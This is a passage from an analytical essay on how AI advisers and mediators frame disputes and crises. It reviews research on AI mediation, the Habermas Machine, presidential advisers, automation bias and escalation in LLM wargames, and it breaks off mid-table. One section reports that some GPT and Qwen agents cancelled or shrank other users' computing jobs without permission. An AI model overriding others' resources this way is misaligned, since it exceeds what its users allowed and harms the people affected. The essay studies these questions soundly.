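The AI mediator also proposed trade-offs at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the novices. In one message, it offered a choice between store credit with an apology and a full refund on return of the jersey. A typical novice just told both sides to compromise. The AI's proposals may explain some of the calmer tone, since a seller answering a concrete proposal has less reason to repeat an accusation.

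The trade-offs seem to have helped when there was something to trade. Hale and Gratch measured this by comparing how each side divided 100 points among the issues:

potential for joint gains = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sides' priorities

This potential is 0 when both sides care about the same issues in the same proportions, and 1 when they care about completely different ones. As it rose, joint gains improved more with the AI mediator than with the human ones, although the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.056). A seller with average priorities would have scored about 0.08 against this buyer, because both cared most about the refund. Any advantage for the AI mediator therefore came mainly from disputes with less typical sellers.

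The AI buyer is a bigger problem for these results than the sample size. In a dispute between people, both sides need to calm down, but here the buyer was a model from the same company as the AI mediator and may have been unusually receptive to the mediator's proposals. The human mediators were also amateurs, so the study doesn't show how the AI compares with a trained professional.

The mediator's messages recast the dispute as a list of things each side wanted and could exchange, instead of an argument about who had lied. A seller could agree to a refund on those terms and still think the buyer was a cheat, and nobody asked the sellers to describe the dispute afterwards.

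### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

In early work on political discussion, AI suggestions mostly changed the tone. *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) paired people who disagreed about gun regulation and had GPT-3 suggest ways to rephrase their messages so that the other person would feel understood. People reported better conversations and were more willing to respect the other side's right to its views, but their opinions on policy didn't change.

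Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) also aimed for agreement in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It works with small groups, typically of five people, who never talk to each other directly.

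1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were holding an election. The group then sees the leading drafts and ranks them itself.
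5. Each person privately criticises the winning statement.
6. The system uses the opinions, the critiques and the first winner to write new drafts, and selects among them in the same way. The group ranks these too, and finally chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The researchers trained both models on earlier participants' ratings and rankings so that the statements would win as much support as possible.

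The voting rule can favour a statement that few people like best. Suppose five western officials discuss the border crisis and rank three statements: "Reinforce the guard posts", "Open talks on patrol schedules" and "Protect the border while keeping the situation stable".

| Officials | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hawks | Reinforce | Protect and keep stable | Talks |
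| Two doves | Talks | Protect and keep stable | Reinforce |
| One undecided | Protect and keep stable | Talks | Reinforce |

The statement about stability beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins under the kind of rule that the Habermas Machine uses, even though only one official ranked it first. The hawks can read it as support for more troops and the doves as support for talks, so the group still hasn't decided what to do. The same rule would also pick a real compromise, such as sending a few guards while opening talks, if one were among the drafts.

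### What the groups agreed on

In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote statements to compete with the machine's, earning a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but Tessler and colleagues found that people endorsed them more strongly even after adjusting for length. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals.

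Participants' positions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by up to 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one such change in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

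Reading the other members' opinions without a group statement did not bring groups closer together. However, groups also converged when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, human or AI, write a shared statement.

Tessler and colleagues measured the weight of minority views by converting the opinions and statements into numbers that placed each text between the two sides. In divided groups, minorities made up 29 percent of members on average and had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements. After the critiques, their weight rose to 36 percent. But the minority also lost some supporters, because participants' own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

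This study also comes closest to measuring whether people adopt an AI's framing. In two-thirds of the discussions, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. But they reported moving closer to the group in only 30 percent of discussions, and no change in 60 percent. Many may have thought the machine put a view they already held into better words.

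The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion shifted in a consistent direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit didn't change.

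One system wrote the statements for every group, so a framing habit would produce this kind of pattern. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved more when the statements leaned towards one side, and found no significant relationship. They conclude that bias in the AI doesn't explain the shifts. But they measured which side a statement favoured, not how it described the problem. Two statements can take the same position on prisons even if one is framed around rehabilitation and the other around cost. Good arguments from other participants could also have caused the shifts. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need human mediators working on the same questions.

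### Does common ground hide disagreement?

The main objection to the Habermas Machine is that it searches for sentences people will endorse, and people can endorse the same sentence for incompatible reasons. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several versions of this criticism. Volpe argues that Habermas himself never said that deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what a system optimises already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. She and Oleart add that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it.

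Very general statements can also be useless. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* discusses a project in which a chatbot questioned people about the values behind their opinions until it reached values that both political sides shared. One was that the wisdom of elders is important. Republicans and Democrats may both believe this, but it gives little guidance on what to do.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a "settled disagreement" instead of a single view, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest statements that say where the group agrees and where it doesn't. They admit that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements, although they found that small groups produced informative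 ones.

The extra weight for minorities is some evidence that the machine didn't simply drop dissent, but it isn't conclusive, because a statement halfway between two positions could set out both clearly or be too vague to offend anyone. Outside judges saw no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority view. A better test would be to ask each member privately what the group had agreed to do and compare the answers.

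Diplomats sometimes use vague wording on purpose. After the 1967 war, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 242, which called for Israeli forces to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English wording leaves unclear whether this means all the territories. The ambiguity helped the resolution pass, and governments have argued about its meaning ever since. Unlike those diplomats, people who accept an AI's smooth summary of their views may not realize which questions it leaves open.

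Other systems focus less on a single statement. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, a platform on which people vote on each other's statements and see how opinion divides into groups. Pol.is would suit the five officials better because it would show them two camps and one undecided colleague. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, raises a different concern, that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. People who never speak to each other can't build much trust, and two governments would need some trust to keep a ceasefire.

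### When each side has its own agent

Rival governments are more likely to use their own AI systems than to share a mediator. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The users were scripted, with no human participants, and their requests competed for something scarce. The agents had to share an overnight computing budget, merge code before a deadline, book urgent patients into a full clinic, or arrange group meals and trips. None of the scenarios involved hostile parties.

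The teams generally did worse than a single coordinator, even when their agents could message each other. With the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible result as a coordinator and 30 percent as a team. In the meal and trip scenarios, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

Many of the failures were mundane. With two of the models, only 10 to 25 percent of the agents in the largest computing teams ever acted. In the group orders, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in front of it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. The unanswered hotline in the border crisis was a similar failure.

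More considerate agents didn't necessarily get better results. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission several times per run. Opus 5 never did this, but runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Clear procedures worked better. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent.

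This is hard to apply directly to a conflict between states, because they wouldn't let one agent allocate the disputed valley. But the results show that agents can exchange messages about a shared problem and still fail to coordinate, so an adviser's habit of describing every crisis as a coordination problem is not enough to solve one.

Using the same model on both sides could create another problem, because its copies may all make the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads and added one sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip. With the warning, nearly all the agents took the same road, presumably because each expected the rest to take the other one. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could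 have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

Two governments that consult the same model might each expect the other to cooperate, as players did when they were told they were playing the Community Game. The road experiment suggests that the governments could also make the same wrong guess about each other at the same time.

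## Are leaders, officials and officers moved in the same way?

Experience in government doesn't seem to protect leaders from an adviser's habitual view of conflict. American presidents made more hostile decisions in meetings where hawkish advisers did more of the talking, though presidents also had some say in who attended. Military training may make people harder to mislead about facts. In a task where participants could check the answers themselves, cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed an AI's wrong answers less than half as often as civilians of a similar age. Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI adviser's framing changes what officials or officers do in a crisis.

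### Presidents and their advisers

Serving politicians respond to frames in questionnaires, but questionnaires leave out the advisers involved in real decisions. For *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023), Jost, Kertzer and colleagues collected archival records of 2,685 foreign policy meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. About 29 percent were formal National Security Council sessions. The rest were informal, and some involved only the president and one adviser.

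Jost and colleagues divide an adviser's counsel into information, recommendations and "problem representation", their term for framing. The Korean War in 1950, for example, could be framed as a civil war or as an act of communist aggression. Jost and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who noted that most Cold War debates depended on whether people had in mind the spiral model, in which each side's precautions frighten the other, or the deterrence model, in which an aggressor looks for signs of weakness. The coordination and resolve accounts of the invented border crisis differ in much the same way.

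The researchers needed a measure of hawkishness that didn't depend on what people said in the meetings, or the argument would have been circular. They used Cold War surveys of American foreign policy elites, which included 15 questions on matters such as using force to contain communism. From these, they built a statistical model that predicted hawkish answers from characteristics such as party, education, birth decade and military service. They then used the model to give each of the 1,134 people in the meetings a score from 0 to 1 based on their biography.

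In a 1954 meeting, for example, Admiral Arthur Radford, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, scores 0.72. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey scores 0.54 and Vice President Richard Nixon 0.42. If Radford spoke twice and the other two once each, the hawkishness of the advice would be:

(2 × 0.72 + 0.54 + 0.42) / 4 = 0.60

Nixon's score shows the weakness of the method. That spring he had publicly raised the possibility of sending American troops to Indochina, yet his hawkishness score was well below the treasury secretary's. The model estimates how hawkish people with Nixon's background tended to be, and he could be very different from them. Such random errors usually make a real relationship look weaker, so they don't explain why Jost and colleagues found one.

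An adviser in the 80th percentile of hawkishness was 72 percent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than one in the 20th percentile. Hawks also used more words about violence and threats, while doves used more about diplomacy. The word counts are fairly crude, though. The researchers measured attention to the adversary's interests by counting words such as "soviet" and "vietnam", which an adviser would also need to propose bombing those countries.

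The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, 702 of them hostile, a category that ranges from threats to the use of force. Jost and colleagues' model predicts 0.13 hostile decisions per meeting with the most dovish mix of advice and 0.41 with the most hawkish, holding other features of the meeting constant. Few presidents would face a choice between those extremes. On the same estimates, a more ordinary rise of 0.1 in average hawkishness goes with about 37 percent more hostile decisions, with a margin of error from roughly 13 to 66 percent.

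The president's own hawkishness had no clear relationship with the decisions, but the sample contains only eight presidents. Dwight Eisenhower scores as fairly dovish, yet his administration accounts for 417 of the 950 decisions, most of them hostile.

### Did presidents pick the advice they wanted?

Presidents choose their advisers and decide whom to invite to meetings. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson shut Vice President Hubert Humphrey out of discussions on Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalation. If presidents usually behave like this, hawkish advice could result from a decision the president has already made.

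Jost and colleagues have good evidence that appointments don't explain the pattern. Differences between administrations account for only 4 to 18 percent of the variation in hawkishness, so most presidents heard from a wide range of people. People appointed to senior posts were no closer to the president's views than the runners-up. The pattern also held when the researchers compared meetings within the same administration and controlled for the agenda.

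Selection inside the meeting is harder to rule out. A president who has decided on an air strike will probably spend the next hour asking generals how to carry it out, which raises the generals' share of the conversation. The best answer to this is a separate analysis that sets the meetings aside and uses only the hawkishness of the council's principal members, month by month. It finds that the United States was more likely to be in a militarised dispute when those members were more hawkish. This isn't proof, because a president can still replace a defence secretary as a crisis builds. But I would need a fairly elaborate story about presidents to explain all these results without any influence from advisers.

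For the question of framing, a more important limit is that Jost and colleagues' methods couldn't separate framing from information in the transcripts, so they analysed the two together. A hawkish adviser brings different facts, a different description of the problem and a different recommendation, all at once. The results therefore show that an adviser's disposition matters, but not how much of its effect comes from framing.

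Even so, this is the closest parallel in real decisions to a model's framing habit. Radford had a stable way of seeing conflicts and, without being told to, applied it to one problem after another, as a model with a framing habit would.

### What an AI adviser has in common with a human one

An AI can match a human adviser's access to the leader, and probably exceed it, because it is available at any hour. It can also control what information reaches the leader. By the mid-1960s, American ambassadors were sending home 400,000 words a day by telegraph, and somebody had to decide what the president would see. A model that summarises cables makes the same kind of selection, often for many readers at once.

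Leaders do ask for information and advice. In a sample of 270 meetings that Jost and colleagues had coded by hand, such requests made up about a third of the presidents' contributions.

But human advisers have other sources of influence. A respected general can give a president political cover for an unpopular ceasefire, or threaten to criticise it in public. An old friend can say things that a president wouldn't accept from a stranger. A chatbot has no reputation with voters and can't resign in protest, so it can influence a president only through its advice.

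An AI adviser's lack of ambition could make it more attractive to some leaders. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled a dictator who needs a competent adviser but fears betrayal. A competent adviser is better at judging when a plot would succeed, so a weak dictator may prefer a mediocre but loyal one. An AI adviser offers competence without that danger. A dictator who trusted it for this reason might keep fewer human advisers who could disagree, making it more likely that the dictator would hear their own assumptions repeated back, as Yarhi-Milo fears.

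How much a model's habit matters also depends on where it enters the discussion. Suppose ten advisers with an average hawkishness of 0.55 speak equally often, and a model that behaves like an adviser with a score of 0.35 replaces one of them. The average falls by 0.02, which on the presidential estimates would mean about 6 percent fewer hostile decisions. If instead all ten people stay but prepare their remarks with the model, and each person's score falls by 0.1, there would be about 27 percent fewer. The estimates come from human advisers in the Cold War, so these numbers are only an illustration. The comparison suggests that a model could matter more if it helped every ministry draft its papers than if it served as one of the advisers.

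Human advisers also correct each other. Some form of debate occurred in 64 percent of the sampled meetings, and dissent came more often from people whose hawkishness differed a lot from the president's. A second model may not provide the same correction if it has the same framing habit as the first.

### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists often measure an adviser's influence with the weight of advice:

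weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

Suppose the western minister in the border crisis thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the eastern army will attack. An AI puts the chance at 60 percent, and the minister settles on 40. The weight is (40 − 30) / (60 − 30), or 0.33, because the minister moved a third of the way to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means the minister ignored the advice, and 1 means the minister adopted the AI's estimate.

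In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to a forecast when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals working for the US government gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. So experience can make officials harder to influence even when the advice would help them.

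This measure is awkward for studying frames because it requires a number from both the adviser and the user, and a frame such as "this is a coordination failure" doesn't provide one. It is also undefined when the adviser agrees with the user, because the denominator is then zero. If a sycophantic model repeated the minister's 30 percent, its weight couldn't be measured, even if the minister became much more certain.

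### Cadets and enemy aircraft

Researchers who study military AI worry about two opposite mistakes. One is automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units' practice of defaulting to automatic settings made the accidents more likely. The other is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that they should rely on it.

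In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied over-reliance on AI and aversion to it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, then saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

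Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Participants identified each aircraft by its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten real rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, usually received a suggestion, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right, whether it came from an AI or a person, and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

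The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

These percentages are shares of all rounds, but the AI was wrong in only about half of them. When it was wrong, it misled roughly 8 percent of cadets and 18 percent of the public. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

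The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less convincing. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets refused correct advice almost nine times out of ten. To reject it, they would also have had to start with the wrong answer, yet they got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The count probably includes many rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. If so, the study can't show whether cadets are as averse to algorithms as civilians, or whether aversion is more common than automation bias.

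Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI training made them better judges of when to rely on the AI, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the AI part of this explanation, because participants' background in AI didn't predict whether they would follow wrong advice. The cadets may instead have been better at the task or tried harder. The public got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, close to what guessing would produce, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take a suggestion. The survey of the public also dates from 2022 and covers nine countries, so the groups differ in more than their training.

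The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. An official label such as "approved for operational use" might therefore increase a model's influence on officers more than the fact that it is an AI.

### A frame has no wing tips

A cadet who looks carefully can catch the AI's mistake about which side an aircraft belongs to. Training officers to verify an AI's output would help them much less with the two accounts of the river valley, because neither account contains a mistake.

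A frame can lead a crew to act against correct machine data. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion. The Navy's investigation also pointed to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit the evidence to the situation they expect. The crew had been fighting Iranian gunboats and thought an attack was coming. An AI adviser that had spent the previous hour describing the situation as an attack could make the same mistake more likely, even if it reported every reading correctly.

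Experiments with practitioners have mostly studied other questions. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran wargames with national security professionals for *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Teams responded less forcefully when an adversary shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. This shows that professionals distinguish sensibly between incidents, but the drone was the target in those games and gave no advice. Paul Lushenko's studies of American officers and cadets are closer to the subject, but they mainly measure attitudes toward military AI. An officer who says that AI needs close oversight may still adopt its description of a crisis.

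No published experiment appears to have varied only an AI adviser's framing of a crisis for officials or officers. Chivvis and Kavanagh's Taiwan blockade workshop included a hypothetical AI assistant in a crisis, but it had no comparison group.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship, and armed personnel were preparing to board it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

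An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the format apparently made it look like any other.

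Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence shortly before the operation and called the operation off when military aircraft were already in the air. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions, and CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying.

The military's checks caught the false report before anyone boarded the ship, but only very late. A single near miss also can't show how often such checks succeed, because the press can't cover false reports that nobody has caught. Schuler adds that the armed forces and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

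The officials could catch this error because it was a false statement about cargo that they could trace to its source. Suppose instead that the chatbot had correctly reported a shipment of industrial pumps, which a country could use in a nuclear programme or a water plant. One version might call it "a suspected proliferation shipment" and another "dual-use trade that needs an explanation". The first would make boarding the ship seem natural, and the second would suggest a call to Beijing. An official who checked either version against the manifest would find the pumps listed and approve the report. To notice the slant, the official would need a colleague who described the same cargo differently.

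## Would a lasting emphasis on stability make decisions about conflict better or worse?

A lasting emphasis on stability would improve the decisions of leaders who are too suspicious of a rival and worsen those of leaders who already judge the rival correctly or trust it too much. The case for a calm advisor therefore depends on whether leaders tend to be too suspicious, which is plausible but disputed. Simple instructions can make a model much less escalatory, but less escalatory advice isn't always better. Changing how officials use the model, for example by having them form a view before they consult it, is more promising, though nobody has tested this in a real crisis.

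### The spiral and deterrence models

Jervis set out the spiral and deterrence models in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Both attribute war to a government's mistaken belief about how a rival will react, but the two beliefs are opposites.

In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival and expects it to back down. The rival is frightened or angry, so it arms itself or widens its aims. The first government concludes that it was too gentle and punishes the rival again. In the border crisis, the warning shots, the eastern battalions and the western alarm about them could be the start of such a spiral.

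In the deterrence model, a government makes a concession expecting it to satisfy a rival, but the rival decides that threats work and demands more. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of course notes on Jervis, describes a second mistake in this model. When the first government finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far. The western government might ignore three crossings and then fight over the fourth, surprising the eastern generals.

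The summer of 1914 is the usual example of a spiral, though historians disagree about it. The usual example of failed concession is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera notes in *What Were They Thinking?* that governments can cause a war by exaggerating a rival's hostility or by underestimating it.

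The course notes suggest four questions for choosing between threats and concessions:

- Does the rival want more than it is asking for, and does it know this about itself?
- Are its claims legitimate?
- Is it strong enough to assume that it won a concession by threatening?
- Would the thing it wants make it easier to take more later?

The answer to the last question is yes if, for instance, the disputed strip of the valley includes the high ground above the western bank. An advisor that goes straight to missing boundary markers and patrol schedules skips all four questions.

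### When a calmer description changes the choice

Suppose the western leader can either reassure the eastern government or deter it. The eastern government may want only security, or it may want to expand. The numbers below are invented scores for how well each choice turns out for the western side.

| | Rival seeks security | Rival wants to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Reassure | 4 | −6 |
| Deter | −2 | 2 |

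If p is the chance that the rival seeks security, the average results are:

reassure = 4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6

deter = −2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p

Reassurance is better when 10p − 6 is greater than 2 − 4p, which means p is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. A leader who puts p at 50 percent should deter, because deterrence scores 0 on average and reassurance scores −1. If an advisor's talk of coordination raises the leader's estimate to 65 percent, reassurance looks better, scoring 0.5 against −0.6 for deterrence.

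The leader has learned no new facts, so whether the change helps depends on the true chance. On average, switching to reassurance gains 1.8 points if that chance is 70 percent, loses 1 point if it is 50 percent, and loses 3.8 points if it is 30 percent.

A 15-point lift changes the decision only when the leader's first estimate is between about 42 and 57 percent. If those estimates are accurate, deterrence was the better choice in all these cases, so the advisor worsens every decision it changes. If the leader always underestimates the chance by 15 points, the advisor corrects the error and improves every decision it changes. If the error is somewhere in between and first estimates are spread evenly over the range, the lift helps on balance over many crises when it is less than twice the error. This advisor would therefore help a leader who is 10 points too suspicious but harm one who is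 5 points too suspicious.

New evidence can undo the effect of a frame. Suppose the eastern army starts to build a road to the river, which 80 percent of expansionist rivals would do but only 40 percent of security-seeking ones. A leader who started at 65 percent should now be at 48 percent:

0.65 × 0.4 / (0.65 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.8) = 0.48

That is low enough to return to deterrence. But a leader who sees every event in the valley as a coordination problem may think both kinds of rival equally likely to build the road. The estimate then stays at 65 percent, however many roads the eastern army builds. This is a bigger danger than the first 15 points because it stops the leader from learning. An adversarial habit would also stop the leader from learning, by making every withdrawal look like a trick.

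Learning about a rival is hard even without a slanted advisor. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, analyse a repeated version of this problem in which governments gradually learn what kind of rival they face but can still fall into spirals, traps and cycles of conflict.

The example also makes the choice look starker than it usually is. Staffing the hotline is sensible against either kind of rival, and the western government could reinforce its guard posts while offering to exchange patrol schedules. The better choice also depends on the scores. If threatening a frightened rival could lead to nuclear war, that outcome might score −10 instead of −2, and reassurance would be better whenever the chance that the rival is frightened is above 36 percent. A leader who put that chance at 50 percent would then favor reassurance without being persuaded.

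### The case for a calm advisor

If Kahneman and Renshon are right that common biases favour hawks, leaders will often be too suspicious, and a habit of emphasising stability would help correct that. According to the course notes, a government in a spiral assumes the other side knows the government had no choice, so it mistakes the other side's reaction for unprovoked malice or a bluff. An advisor that habitually asks how both sides got into the situation counters this mistake.

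An emphasis on stability might also help prevent hasty decisions. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2026, Slovic and Lin argue that AI could cause a nuclear war without launching a weapon or recommending a strike. They expect it to amplify people's existing blind spots and to speed up escalation by delivering warnings, images and interpretations faster than leaders can absorb them. This could happen even with accurate information. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official suspects the worst. An advisor that also offered an innocent explanation might give the official more time to think.

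Their main evidence concerns psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep up with the number of victims. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 Americans considered an imagined ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a city would end it sooner and save American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent when it would kill 2 million. When people later compared both strikes, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent.

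Nobody in that experiment consulted an AI, so it supports the argument's claim about human blind spots, but the claim about AI remains a prediction. The experiment also gives a reason to distrust calm language. People had accurate casualty figures but gave them little weight, and 100,000 deaths looked moderate beside a worse option. An advisor that calls a strike "limited" and lists it beside a larger one could have the same effect. GPT-5.2 described its nuclear strikes in such terms in Payne's games.

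Alex de Waal of Tufts University gives an example of advice that might have slowed a real decision. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, he describes asking Claude for a memo to the president on joining Israel in an attack on Iran, based only on material available by February 26, 2026. Claude estimated a 10 to 15 percent chance of rapid political collapse in Iran and a 40 to 50 percent chance of a prolonged regional war. It predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear, and it warned of "severe and in several dimensions irreversible strategic costs".

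In the memo, Claude was cautious about this war but not about coercion in general, since its alternatives included covert sabotage and maximum-pressure sanctions. The memo is also weak evidence of a habit of caution, because de Waal's prompt asked for risks and for how Iran would retaliate. He checked that none of the cited sources were too recent, but Claude could still have picked up later information elsewhere. One memo also can't show whether Claude would have warned just as strongly against a war that would have gone well.

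### The case against one

An AI advisor that habitually favors stability could weaken deterrence even if the leader it advises never makes a concession. The eastern government can describe the border crisis to the same commercial model hundreds of times and learn what advice its western rival is likely to get. If the model nearly always recommends patience, another crossing looks less risky. No government could have questioned a rival's human adviser this way. The tactic would work less well where a model's recommendations vary from one attempt to the next, as they often did in the nuclear benchmark.

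An emphasis on stability also favours whoever is ahead. Suppose the western state expelled eastern farmers from the valley 30 years ago, and the patrols are crossing the line that the expulsion created. An advisor that starts its description from the missing boundary markers treats that line as normal and the farmers' claim as a risk to manage. Martin Luther King Jr. made this complaint about white moderates in his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail, writing that they preferred the absence of tension to the presence of justice. The course notes also suggest a practical problem. Governments tend to forget the injuries they have done to others and so mistake a legitimate grievance for malice, and an advisor that never mentions the grievance won't correct that mistake.

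A leader also needs to know how the adversary thinks. If eastern generals see the valley as a contest of will, they may take an offer to exchange patrol schedules as a sign of weakness, whatever the western government means by it. A model that describes both sides as wanting predictability hides this risk from the western leader. The leader can partly fix this fairly easily by asking the model how the most suspicious eastern general would describe the same week.

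### One model for both sides, or one each

If rival governments consult the same model, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly deciding that the other is expansionist. If they use separate models whose errors are independent, both governments make this mistake 4 percent of the time and at least one does 36 percent of the time. If they share a model that always misleads both or neither, both figures are 20 percent. Sharing a model therefore reduces the risk of a spiral if one government's mistake is enough to start it, but increases the risk if both must be mistaken.

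A shared model might not treat both governments alike, since models in the 2025 benchmark recommended force more often to some countries than to others.

A different risk arises if the two leaders use different AI models. A western leader whose advisor stresses stability might pull troops back, while the eastern leader's advisor describes the withdrawal as a retreat under pressure. In the deterrence model, this is how conflict starts. Neither leader would see the other's advice, so each might think the other's reaction irrational.

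A shared model could make people within a single alliance or ministry describe problems more alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found a similar pattern in data-science contests. Programmers with AI assistants still chose diverse approaches to the problems themselves, but the same arbitrary number, 42, spread widely as the starting point for their random-number generators, a choice they left to the model. An official usually chooses the question and leaves the description of the situation to the model, so the description is the part most likely to converge.

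Reliance on similar AI advisors can be harmful even when their advice is good. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that relying on a common algorithm can benefit each user and still leave society worse off. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) applies this result to writing. But similarity is hard to measure. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) found that estimates of how alike models are can almost vanish when the analyst changes the baseline. Allied ministries read many of the same reports and agreed on a great deal before they had chatbots, so their agreement now should be compared with that earlier level.

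### Changing the model's instructions

The most direct remedy is to adjust the model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with a small open model, Mistral 7B, playing eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. They changed either the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and ran each version ten times.

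| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
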